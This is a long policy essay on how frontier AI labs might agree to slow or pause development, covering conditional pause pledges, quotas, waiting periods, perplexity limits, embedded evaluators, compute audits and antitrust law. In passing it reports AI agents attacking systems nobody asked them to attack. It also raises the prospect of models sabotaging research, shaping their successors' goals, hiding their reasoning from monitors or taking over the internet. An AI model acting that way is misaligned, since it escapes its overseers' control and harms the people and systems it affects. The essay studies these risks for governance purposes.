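Anthropic has made a different kind of offer, which doesn't require any developer to concede to a rival. *When AI Builds Itself*, its June 2026 essay by Favaro and Clark, argued that the world should have the option of slowing or pausing frontier development. If there were systems for checking that developers had really stopped, Anthropic wrote, "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause", provided that others at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. In the same passage, which Constellation Research's *My internal monologue reading Anthropic's big idea posts* reproduces, Anthropic also promised to help build those systems.

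Fortune overstated the essay by describing it as a call for an industry-wide pause. Anthropic wanted to make a pause possible and predicted that it would join one. Its wording, "we expect," is also weaker than the "we commit" in OpenAI's Charter.

Anthropic set demanding requirements for a pause. It wanted well-resourced labs in several countries to stop under the same conditions and verify one another's compliance, as Felstead (2026) recounts in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* At least one Chinese developer would probably have to join, so Anthropic might keep going even if every other American lab stopped. It argued that pausing alone would only "change who the front-runner is". It also wrote that a credible pause must specify "what triggers it, what lifts it, and who adjudicates", but did not propose answers.

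Some critics doubted that Anthropic meant it. According to Outlook Business, the AI researcher Gary Marcus thought the company wanted people to "talk about an option they don't actually plan to take" as it prepared to go public. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to Donald Trump, accused Anthropic of warning that self-improving AI could end humanity and then racing ahead anyway.

Their suspicion is hard to test, because a conditional promise requires nothing of a developer until its condition is met. How much money and staff Anthropic puts into verification will be better evidence of its intentions than the essay.

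### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic sets out its more formal commitments in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July, a month after the essay. None of the five changes Anthropic listed was a promise to pause alongside its rivals.

Until February 2026, Anthropic had promised not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, whatever its rivals did. It then rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) and dropped its commitment to pause, but did not lower any existing safeguards, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI. Anthropic argued that if it paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Semafor reported an executive's view that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors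 are blazing ahead".

The current policy contains three commitments that depend on competitors.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises | Whether it would delay |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | To require a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk | Yes, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead |
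| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk | To match or exceed these competitors' overall reduction of risk | Yes, until it has done so |
| There is strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

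A model counts as "highly capable" if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It also counts if AI progress has doubled in speed, probably because of automated research, and seems likely to accelerate further. Anthropic has revised this threshold twice since February and admits that it "has proven difficult to operationalize".

The first commitment fits the race model by Armstrong and colleagues, in which a team with a larger lead can take more care. The second gives rivals a reason to prove that their models are safe, because Anthropic would then have to be at least as careful.

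But the most likely situation seems to be one that neither commitment covers, in which several labs are close together and one of them is careless. Suppose Anthropic and two competitors all have highly capable models, and only one of the competitors can show that it has contained the risk. Anthropic is not clearly in the lead, and not every competitor has strong safeguards, so it has no duty to delay. It could go ahead partly on the grounds that its own models add little to the danger others already pose. If that argument played a major role, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints some of the directors, would both have to approve the decision.

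Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it can still pause when its policy doesn't require it, and the policy now says it would "strongly consider" doing so. This lets its leaders be cautious but gives rivals little to rely on.

### OpenAI's option to lower its safeguards

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out safeguards for models with dangerous capabilities, such as helping a novice make a known biological weapon. It allows OpenAI to lower these safeguards if another developer releases such a model without comparable ones. OpenAI reasons that the rival's release would already have increased the danger, so OpenAI's safeguards could do less to reduce it.

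OpenAI must first rigorously confirm what the rival has done. It may then lower its safeguards only if this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it must publicly acknowledge the change. To avoid a race to the bottom, it must also stay "more protective" than the rival and share information to prove it.

A requirement to stay more protective than the worst lab is a weak limit. Suppose Labs A, B and C each have safeguards that score 8 out of 10, and then Lab C releases a dangerous model with safeguards that score 2. Labs A and B could both drop to 3 and still be more protective than C, although the average would fall from 8 to less than 3. The requirement not to increase overall risk is stronger, but OpenAI would judge for itself whether it had met that requirement, while under pressure from a competitor with fewer restrictions.

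In the same framework, OpenAI made a promise that does not depend on its rivals, to halt development of any model that reached a "Critical" level of capability until it had specified adequate safeguards. In August 2026 it paused its largest planned training run while it prepared a new version of the framework, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). The new version may change the provision about rivals.

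### When conditional promises lead to joint action

Suppose Labs A, B and C each promise to pause if the other two do. If each waits until it sees the others pause, none of them ever will. The labs would be keeping their promises in that case, as they would if they all paused. Both outcomes are stable, as in the assurance game, and the promises alone do not determine which one happens.

Small differences in wording can decide it. In the table, Lab A has a model that it considers unsafe.

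| | Lab A pauses if | Lab B pauses if | Lab C pauses if | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One lab will go first | its own model is unsafe | one other lab has paused | both others have paused | A pauses, then B, then C |
| No lab will go first | one other lab has paused | one other lab has paused | both others have paused | Nobody pauses |
| The labs start together | both others have signed | both others have signed | both others have signed | All pause on an agreed date |

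The first two rows differ only in Lab A's promise. Anthropic made a similar change in February 2026, when it stopped promising to act regardless of its rivals. This probably didn't prevent a joint pause, since no major rival seems to have promised to follow Anthropic's lead. But it removed a lab that might have paused first, just as other developers were starting to talk about slowing down together.

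The arrangement in the last row works because each lab's promise depends on its rivals signing, not on seeing them pause. A lab can sign without falling behind, because it has to stop only once all the others have signed. Many international treaties similarly take effect once enough countries have ratified them.

The labs would still have to decide how many signatures are enough. If all three must sign, Lab C can block the pause by refusing. If A and B are willing to pause without C, C loses its veto but might overtake them. That risk might be acceptable if C is a year behind, but probably not if it is level with them. Anthropic's phrase "at or near the frontier" doesn't specify which developers would have such a veto.

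A joint start also does not stop a lab from cheating later. In the earlier assurance game with no bonus for building AGI, a lab did better to comply only if it was more than half sure that its rival would. Suppose a lab is 80% sure that each rival will comply, the rivals decide independently, and one cheat is enough to ruin the agreement. The chance that all of them comply is 64% with two rivals but 41% with four, so with four the lab would do better to race. Larger agreements therefore need better checks, even if each lab trusts every other lab as much as it would in a smaller one.

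### A trigger, a judge and a date

A promise that rivals could rely on would need a named trigger, a judge and a date.

The trigger should be something the parties can recognise before the danger arrives. Labs could easily disagree about whether a model is "close to AGI" or "highly capable". OpenAI's November 2026 proposal for shared thresholds would start with a check on how well people can monitor a model, but it does not specify how a lab would pass, as *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) notes. A crude test that every lab accepts may be more useful than a better one that each lab interprets for itself.

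A judge matters most for the stop-and-assist clause, because if two labs with similar models both adopted it, each could believe it was ahead and neither would stop. An independent panel could estimate each lab's chance of building AGI within two years and decide which was ahead. OpenAI accepted a similar panel in its 2025 agreement with Microsoft. The panel would need information about unreleased models, perhaps from embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors with employee-like access to a lab.

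The Charter would also be stronger if it set a deadline for action. For example, the panel could publish its estimates every January, and OpenAI could have 60 days to open talks with any qualifying rival whose chance was above 50%. For a joint pause, a fixed starting date would prevent the labs from waiting for one another, and a review date would reassure labs that feared stopping indefinitely.

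In the three-lab example, the full promise might bind the labs if all three sign it by 1 March. If the panel later found that any lab's model had passed an agreed test, all three would stop training more capable models within 14 days. The pause would last six months, unless the panel found sooner that the labs' safeguards were adequate. Outsiders could check whether the labs had kept a promise like this.

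Precise terms would also make labs less willing to sign a promise. Felstead argues that the features that make a pause effective are also evidence of an agreement between competitors, so precise terms could create legal risk. A lab that signed might also have to stop in the month before it planned to train its best model. OpenAI took on no such risk in 2018, when it left for later what would trigger its promise, what form its assistance would take and who would judge.

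## What an agreement could require, and how it could be checked

Labs willing to sign an agreement would still have to decide what it obliged them to do. "Pacing the frontier" became a popular idea in 2026, but Leicht (2026) argued in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that "no one knows what that means". He thought the idea was easy to support but that any particular mechanism was much harder to defend, since they all have flaws. Researchers and lab leaders have described four designs in some detail: quotas for safety work, waiting periods before a new model may help build later ones, capability thresholds, and joint pauses after failed tests.

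### Amodei's plan

The fullest proposal from the head of a lab combines several of these. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about that summer, mainly through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems. The second was the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's agents attacked systems that nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm of agents that behaved no better could take over the entire internet.

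He thought calls for a pause in 2023 had made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of stronger ones. Researchers can learn far more from current models, so he believed an extra year or two could now greatly reduce the risk. If he is right, moving a researcher into safety achieves more in 2026 than it would have in 2023.

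Amodei's plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

1. Each frontier lab gives outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access.
2. Labs in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law makes this difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

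In the November sequel, Amodei turned the plan into five principles for legislation. Parekh (2026), who summarised them in the newsletter *AI: Reset to Zero*, notes that they would apply only to companies at or near the frontier:

- Labs would assess a frontier model's risks when they began to train it or use it internally, not just at release, and would disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies, or third parties they license, would test models and could block a release or an internal training run.
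- Outside evaluators would work inside the labs.
- Labs would have to wait before using a significantly more capable model to improve the next one.
- Labs could not train or deploy models above certain capability thresholds without matching gains in safety and security.

In a follow-up, Parekh described the testing powers and the thresholds together as "something close to a license to train". Labs could write most of these terms into a private agreement, but they would have to give someone else the power to stop a training run.

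None of the five principles sets a quota for safety work. Amodei's plan would limit how fast labs go and let them decide how to use the extra time, although he insists they must use it well.

### Quotas for staff, money and computing power

Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and more than 20 other researchers made the best-known call for a quota. In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, published in *Science* in 2024, they asked large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. "Ethical use" could include work on privacy or bias, which would do little to prevent a loss of control.

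A quota moves effort directly, and labs can adopt one without agreeing on how capable their models are. But a quota set as a share of a growing budget may not slow capabilities research. Suppose a lab spends $10 billion a year on research, 5% of it on safety. If it doubles the budget and raises the safety share to a third, it will spend about $13.3 billion on capabilities, 40% more than before. Gan's model gave a similar result for computing power, where a higher safety share achieved little as long as labs could choose how much to put into capabilities.

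In the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) suggested that US labs might have to use at least 70% of their compute to serve customers and at least 25% for safety research. That would leave at most 5% for everything else, including training the next model. They drew up their proposals in about a week and called them tentative, so the exact percentages matter less than the idea of limiting the compute left for other work.

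They also proposed requiring a lab to publish all the code and results from its safety compute, with limited exceptions. Auditors would then not have to decide what counts as safety research, because a lab that used this compute for capabilities research would be giving its discoveries to competitors.

A publication rule would discourage secret capabilities work, but not work that helps every lab. OpenAI published its research on RLHF in 2022, and a similar project could meet the rule while speeding up the whole industry. The rule would also need carefully chosen exceptions, because some safety research, such as a new way of getting around a model's safeguards, is dangerous to publish.

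A lab could also promise to cap its capabilities research instead of setting a minimum for safety. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, proposed a cap of 15% of compute. They roughly estimated that starting in January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", a period of very rapid self-improvement by AI, by a year. They illustrated the idea with a cap of about 20%:

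| Use of a lab's compute | Without a cap | With a cap |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research | 64% | 19% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Classifiers that screen for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other research, including safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

In this example, the lab cuts the share for capabilities research by 45 percentage points. Of these, 32 go to serving customers and only seven go to other research, which includes safety. The extra sales would make the cap easier for a company to accept, but an agreement meant to expand safety research would also need a minimum for safety.

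Staff quotas are harder to define than compute quotas, since one engineer may work on both safety and capabilities in the same week. Staff quotas also leave out research done by AI agents. Any quota measures the resources a lab uses rather than the quality of its research, so a reluctant lab could fill it with weak projects.

### Waiting periods

During a waiting period, a lab may not use its newest model to improve later ones. Amodei proposes a legally required wait of 60 to 90 days. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version for itself, which still allows safety and security researchers to use the model. An exemption like this would move effort into safety research, because the lab's most capable model would be available only for safety and security work during the wait.

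The effect depends on how often a lab produces a new frontier model. The table assumes four a year. Its last two columns assume, purely for illustration, that each new model makes capabilities research 10% or 50% faster than the previous one did.

| Length of wait | Days covered per year | Share of the year | Research days lost, if 10% faster | Research days lost, if 50% faster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
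| 14 days | 56 | 15% | 5 | 19 |
| 60 days | 240 | 66% | 22 | 80 |
| 75 days | 300 | 82% | 27 | 100 |
| 90 days | 360 | 99% | 33 | 120 |

The delay is at most the number of days covered, because older models stay usable and people can carry on with their own research. With a new model every 91 days and a 75-day wait, a lab's best permitted model would be between 75 and 166 days old, instead of between 0 and 91. The lab would still benefit from every model, but 75 days later. The wait would therefore slow research very little if each model is a slightly better researcher than the last, and a lot if the improvement is large.

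The rule would barely slow labs while AI contributed little to research, and would slow them most once AI had started to improve itself quickly, which is the situation Amodei is worried about.

Lifland and colleagues suggested a much longer wait of perhaps nine months. If labs produced four models a year, they would be doing their research with models about three generations behind the newest. They thought a longer wait would also help by delaying the point at which an AI system could sabotage research or shape its successor to share its goals.

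In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, Lifland and Dean (2026, posting as elifland and romeo) judged a cap on compute about as good as a deployment lag or slightly better, but said they might well change their minds. They would ideally combine the two, because a cap slows research immediately while a lag has more of its effect in the long run.

A waiting period needs clear rules about when it starts. Amodei's version would apply to a "significantly more capable" model. If that meant a gain of five points on some index, a lab could avoid the wait by releasing a series of models that each gained four. A lab could also use unfinished versions of a model for months while training continued, unless the rule covered those too.

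The safety exemption is another weak point, because work done under it could also help capabilities research. Suppose safety researchers use the new model to write software that finds errors in training runs. That software would make the next model safer, and probably cheaper to train. If capabilities researchers could use the software on day 15 of a 75-day wait, they would benefit from the new model 60 days early.

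### Capability thresholds

A threshold works differently, because a lab can shorten its own delay by doing the safety work. Suppose labs may not train a more capable model until their monitoring systems catch 95% of deliberately planted misbehaviour, and one lab's systems catch 80%. Adding 1,000 engineers to capabilities research would not get this lab to its next model sooner, but adding them to monitoring might. Even without a quota, the lab would have a reason to move people into monitoring, and to move more of them the further behind it was.

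Amodei considered limits on compute in September but preferred thresholds by November. According to Parekh, this was because thresholds reward a lab for making models safer, whereas limits on compute only slow it down.

Altman and Brockman published their own proposal on the same day as Amodei's principles. Its two principles are that "there should be evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people", as OpenAI put it, and that a lab should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. Constantin reported that the limits could loosen as safety methods improved and as people's own abilities grew. The first threshold would depend on whether people could still monitor what models were doing.

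Altman and Brockman also wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that gave up human control, and that every frontier lab should be willing to say the same. If OpenAI means this, its mission is conditional on safety. Thresholds are the easiest of the four designs to reconcile with a mission to build AGI, because the lab can keep building as long as it meets the requirements for each step.

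It is hard to decide which safeguards are sufficient. If the required safeguards are weak, labs will pass each threshold without moving anyone into safety research. If they are very demanding, labs may press for weaker ones once the delay becomes expensive. Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim (2026), *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, wrote that no method exists for getting strong evidence that it is safe to continue, and that researchers are unlikely to find one soon. A threshold might then become an indefinite pause that nobody had agreed to. Thresholds also have little effect on a lab that is far below them, which can put all its effort into capabilities.

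### Perplexity as a measure of capability

Labs that agreed on thresholds would need a way to measure how capable a model is. Pachocki argued for using perplexity in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026).

A language model reads a text and, at each point, assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. To measure perplexity, researchers look at the probability *p* that the model gave to each token that actually came next. Over *N* tokens,

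log-perplexity = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *N*.

A perfect predictor would score 0. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of 50% would score 0.69. Its perplexity would be 2, the same as for a choice between two equally likely options.

Pachocki published scores for OpenAI's models on a fixed sample of text. The right-hand column shows the typical probability of the correct token that each score implies, assuming the scores use natural logarithms.

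| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% |
| Model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics | about 0.76 | 47% |
| Where Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | about 50% |

Most code and prose is easy to predict, and the last few percentage points come from the parts that require understanding, which is why the differences are small for such a large change in ability.

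OpenAI's current models score below 0.8, and the scores have been falling quickly. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), a post for the evaluation group METR, examined 13 of the company's models and found that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take more than two and a half years at the old rate, but less than five months at the new one. Labs would therefore have to agree on a limit soon for it to apply before Pachocki's window.

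Pachocki proposed "common limits" that labs would not cross until they had reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. His example of a milestone was a successor to the current practice of reading a model's written reasoning. He argued that surprising new abilities come mainly from better prediction, and that perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, would remain a useful measure however much of the research AI was doing.

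There is also some evidence that perplexity tracks the danger that OpenAI's first threshold is about. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects results showing that models with lower perplexity can do more without writing down their reasoning. People who monitor models by reading that reasoning would see less of what the models were doing. A limit on perplexity might therefore preserve this kind of monitoring for longer, even if it were a poor limit on overall capability.

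*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) recounts four problems that Pachocki named with his own measure. Comparing labs is difficult. A score does not correspond to any particular ability that evaluators could test. The measure leaves out progress made after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Nobody knows how low the score can go, because some text is unpredictable even in principle.

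The comparison problem is probably the easiest to solve. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their score per token. For example, a model might give a word a probability of 25%. If the word is one token, it contributes 1.39 to the log-perplexity. If it is two tokens with a probability of 50% each, each contributes only 0.69, although the model is no better at predicting the word. Dividing the total by the number of characters instead of tokens removes the difference. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily test every lab on a shared set of texts.

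Predicting a model's abilities from its score is harder. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), observed that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which score. A limit of 0.70 would therefore be partly a guess. This doesn't trouble Larsen and colleagues, because they think labs should slow down now, whatever abilities would appear at the next score.

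### Kaplan's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed the proposal, published Anthropic's scores and offered to work with OpenAI on shared measures, but he saw three drawbacks in using perplexity as a limit.

A limit on perplexity does not account for reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. Kaplan's figures for OpenAI's models appear in 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), a Chinese news report on the exchange. GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same perplexity but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal index of overall capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower perplexity than o3 but scored only 137, against 149 for o3. A perplexity limit would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

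OpenAI's history is an even stronger example. Don't Worry About the Vase notes that GPT-5.2, released almost three years after GPT-4, has a similar perplexity. Nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period therefore came from later stages of training. If labs had agreed in 2023 not to train models with lower perplexity than GPT-4, they could still have made most of that progress.

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, tried to estimate this by comparing 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. Among models with the same perplexity, scores on a general capability index rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points for the best open models overall. Ivanov concluded that a cap on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress, if the result also holds for the leading labs' closed models. He was unsure it would, and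 labs under a cap would probably put more effort into reinforcement learning than these developers did.

The second drawback Kaplan names is that a lab could easily game the measure by changing its training in ways that worsen the score without weakening the model. In an extreme case described by Larsen and colleagues, a model that never produced the letter Z would have infinite perplexity, because it would give some correct tokens a probability of zero, but it could still be extremely capable. Auditors would spot that trick at once, but they might miss subtler ones. To catch those, they would have to read the lab's training code and data, and perhaps train the model a little further to see whether it had hidden abilities.

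Kaplan also worried that a limit would push labs towards reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce misaligned behaviour. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and evidence that flaws in some of them contributed to recent incidents. If he is right, a limit on perplexity alone could make each new model somewhat less capable but more dangerous for its level of ability.

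Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, highlights another point from Kaplan's reply, that labs could use the time under a limit to find better ways of training models. Larsen and colleagues call the result an "overhang", a stock of discoveries that a lab has made but not yet used. Capabilities could jump if the limit ended or a lab broke it, and thieves could steal the discoveries and use them elsewhere. Most ways of slowing AI have some version of this problem. For example, a lab under a compute cap could switch its computers back to capabilities research, and a lab under a waiting period has a better model ready to use.

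Kaplan would keep perplexity but add measures of a fully trained model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Pachocki had already suggested "perplexity and other measurements", so their proposals are similar. The extra measures also have weaknesses. Pachocki expects models to become more aware of when people are testing them, which would make the results less reliable. Anthropic has also found it difficult to define a threshold for the acceleration of AI research in its own safety policy.

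Larsen and colleagues still supported a perplexity limit if a reasonable third party enforced it, because the labs could improve an imperfect standard once they had one. This seems right for a temporary limit, but Kaplan's objection about reinforcement learning is too serious for labs to rely on perplexity alone for a lasting one.

### Pausing together after a failed test

Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed a different kind of trigger in their 2023 paper *Coordinated Pausing*. Developers would test their models for dangerous capabilities. When a model failed a test, its developer would pause some of its research and notify the other developers, who would pause related work too. They would then study the dangerous capability, put precautions in place, and resume only after meeting certain safety standards.

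Alaga and Schuett described four versions of the scheme. Labs could pause voluntarily under public pressure, or sign an agreement that specified when they would pause. They could also appoint one auditor to test all their models, or a law could require both the tests and the pauses.

The main attraction of a joint pause is that a lab would lose less by reporting a bad result, because its rivals would pause too and it would not fall behind them. A lab that had to pause alone would have a reason to avoid difficult tests. A joint pause would also give staff from several labs a specific safety problem to work on at the same time.

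But the scheme could interrupt work often. Suppose four labs each produce a model every three months, and each model has an independent 10% chance of failing its tests. The chance that at least one fails is 34% each quarter, so all four labs would pause about once every nine months. Labs that had passed would come to resent the pauses, and might press for easier tests. A pause would hurt a lab that was about to release a strong model more than one that had just released its own, and a struggling lab might even welcome it.

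Labs would also have to define "related" work in advance. If one lab's model turned out to be good at helping people make biological weapons, the other labs might need to stop training on biological data, or stop training larger models altogether. The narrower definition would move a few specialists into safety, while the broader one could move thousands of people.

Lifland and colleagues propose a simpler, temporary pause, in which the US government would forbid labs to improve their frontier models until it had better rules. The government could enforce the pause by requiring labs to use all their compute to serve customers. Lifland and colleagues think the government could impose such a pause with almost no preparation. As described, though, it would leave no compute for safety research either, so it would delay AI progress without moving much effort into safety.

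The long-term system that Lifland and colleagues prefer is closer to that of Alaga and Schuett, but it would be triggered by an estimate of risk instead of a failed test. Independent assessors would estimate the risk each lab was creating, and the lab would have to keep it below a limit, for example a 1% existential risk per month, which adds up to more than 11% over a year. A lab could stay under the limit by switching to safer methods, even if they were ten times less efficient, and it would have more reason to do so if its rivals faced the same limit. However, nobody has a reliable way to tell a 1% risk from a 3% one, and Lifland and colleagues accept that such subjective estimates would leave the system vulnerable to an incompetent or malicious government.

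### Evaluators inside the labs

Whatever terms the labs agreed to, each would want to know that its rivals were keeping them. Amodei thinks embedded evaluators, such as staff from METR, are the key to this. Under his plan, they would check that a lab followed its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both its finished models and how it trained them.

Amodei cites banking as a precedent, since supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's own staff. Parekh, who spent two decades at Goldman Sachs, found this the most familiar of the five principles. Unlike an evaluator who receives only a finished model and a report, an examiner on site can ask follow-up questions, compare managers' statements with the records, and notice when a team has been moved.

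The arrangement also protects trade secrets, because an evaluator can see a lab's code and tell its rivals only whether the lab has complied. But the law prevents a bank from making its supervisors leave. Without a similar law, a lab could remove its evaluators, which may make them reluctant to report something embarrassing. They may also come to share the lab's views after months of working with its staff. Rotating evaluators between labs and paying them from a common fund would reduce both problems.

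Evaluators would need records as well as access. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) proposes that labs regularly report how they use their compute and that independent auditors verify the reports. He argues, with medium confidence, that nearly every way of slowing AI, including waiting periods, requires verified reporting. Without it, a lab could break the rules on computers that nobody was monitoring.

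The website for Dean and Larsen's (2026) proposal describes how a lab could report how much of its computing goes to capabilities. The lab would log every job run on its computers, recording the hours, chip type, user, model and data. It would adjust the hours for each chip's power, since newer chips do more work per hour. It would then sort the jobs into capabilities and other work, and publish the totals after an audit.

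Dean and Larsen say the basic version would not be robust enough for a real slowdown, when labs would have strong reasons to cheat. They think auditors could limit the error to about 6% with extra measures. If that means 6% of all the lab's compute, a lab under a 15% cap could use up to 21% for capabilities. A rival might accept this if it were well ahead, but less readily if the two labs were level.

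### Relabelled research and secret work

Evaluators would probably notice an undeclared training run for a frontier model, because it takes a large share of a lab's computers for weeks or months. Mislabeled research is harder to catch. A lab might log a job as training a safety classifier, and an auditor would have to understand the experiment to know whether it also tested a new training method, as some experiments really would do both.

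Serving customers can also hide research. A lab can use its models' answers to customers as training data for the next model, so Dean and Larsen's sample disclosure separately counts part of the compute used to answer customers. Some business customers pay for a service in which the lab keeps no record of their requests. This protects their privacy, but it leaves auditors with no records to check, and a lab could disguise its own research as work for such a customer.

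The same difficulty is greater with waiting periods, because evaluators would have to judge what people were using the new model for. If a safety researcher asked it to speed up some code, and a colleague on another team later used that code, evaluators would see only a permitted request in the logs. They could sample requests and interview staff, but they could not track how every file was later used.

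A company could do secret work outside its own lab by renting computers through a subsidiary or paying another firm to run its experiments. Evaluators inside its offices might never hear about it. Suppliers' records of chip sales and cloud contracts would help reveal such work, since a large cluster is expensive and someone has to sell or rent it.

A researcher could work out a better training method on a whiteboard, and logs of computing power would not show it. Small experiments might be enough to test the idea, and the lab could wait until the agreement ended to use it at full scale. For this reason, Stein-Perlman considers it essential to limit AI research itself, not just training runs. Larsen and colleagues would also restrict research into new pretraining methods, but evaluators can check how many computers a project uses much more easily than they can check what its researchers have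 learned.

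## Whether competition law allows labs to slow down together

An agreement with precise terms and good checks might still be illegal. The frontier labs compete for the same customers, and courts are suspicious of rivals who agree to offer customers less. In the United States, where the leading labs or their parent companies are based, the main law is Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890, which prohibits "every contract, combination ..., or conspiracy, in restraint of trade".

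Section 1 applies only to agreements. A lab can pause on its own without breaking it, and rivals who notice can do the same, because US courts do not treat companies as conspirators merely for matching one another's behaviour. Anthropic's 14-day wait before it uses a new model for research therefore doesn't break Section 1. The legal risk begins when labs make promises to each other, and most labs say they would need such promises before slowing down much.

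### The two tests

Courts treat a few kinds of agreement between competitors as illegal "per se", including agreements to fix prices, divide up markets or limit output. The companies cannot defend such an agreement by explaining why they made it. Courts judge most other agreements by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits for competition against the harm. A joint pause could be lawful only if a court judged it by the rule of reason.

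In *NCAA v. Board of Regents*, a 1984 case about televised college football, the Supreme Court said that output limits are ordinarily condemned per se because they are so likely to harm competition. But some industries need restraints to have a product at all. Sports teams, for example, must agree on rules before they can sell tickets to a match. The Court therefore judged the NCAA's restraints under the rule of reason, and still found them unlawful.

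The Justice Department can bring civil or criminal antitrust cases, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), state attorneys general and private customers can bring civil ones. Private plaintiffs can claim treble damages, which are three times what they lost. If ten million subscribers each paid $20 a month, and a court found that an agreed slowdown made a year's subscription worth 5% less, their loss would be $120 million and the labs would owe $360 million.

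### From shared findings to a joint pause

Nicholas Felstead, a fellow at the Center for Law & AI Risk, has examined how these tests might apply to frontier labs. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) is the longest treatment, and he argued for similar reforms in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026). He thinks most safety cooperation would probably survive the rule of reason, but agreements that slow labs down are the hard cases.

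Labs can share safety findings with fairly little legal risk if they leave out commercial information. A lab could tell its rivals how a model got around a safeguard without giving the model's price or release date. Notifying rivals before deploying a powerful model would be riskier, because it would reveal roughly when a competing product would arrive.

Joint testing raises much the same problem. A lab that tests a rival's unreleased model learns what the model can do, and may work out when the rival plans to sell it. When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, they used only public ones. Felstead suggests that fear of regulators may have been the reason, but a wish to protect trade secrets would explain it just as well. An outside tester who reported only the safety results would reduce both concerns.

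Courts are also likely to judge common standards under the rule of reason, but labs can use such standards to keep competitors out. A rule that every model must pass $50 million of tests would inconvenience OpenAI but put a small start-up out of business. Labs could lower this risk by working through an open standards organisation and making the required tests depend on how capable a model is.

An agreed research quota is legally riskier. Felstead defines output restrictions as agreements to limit the "production, development, or availability" of products, though he doesn't discuss quotas. If labs agreed to spend at most 15% of their compute on capabilities research, each would be promising to develop its products more slowly. That would restrict competition on model quality, which is one of the main ways labs compete.

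An agreement to spend a minimum share of each lab's budget on safety would be easier to defend, because a lab with a growing budget could comply without cutting capabilities research. But labs would have to pay for the extra safety work separately. If they agreed to charge customers a minimum price to fund it, a court would condemn the agreement as per se illegal price fixing, however they spent the money.

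A joint pause looks most like an output limit, because competitors would be agreeing not to develop or release products. In his June article on pauses, Felstead compared the versions of coordinated pausing that Alaga and Schuett had proposed. Purely voluntary pauses raise little concern, a contract between labs raises a lot, and separate contracts with a shared auditor fall in between. With the shared auditor, one lab's failed test would still reduce another lab's output, but the labs could argue that courts should apply the rule of reason because the auditor is independent and uses objective tests.

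Felstead compares the auditor to arrangements that an industry needs to have a product at all. The comparison seems weak, since labs already sell models without agreeing on when to pause. The labs would have to argue that nobody will be able to sell advanced AI safely without such an agreement, and a court might be reluctant to accept that prediction.

### Safety as a defence

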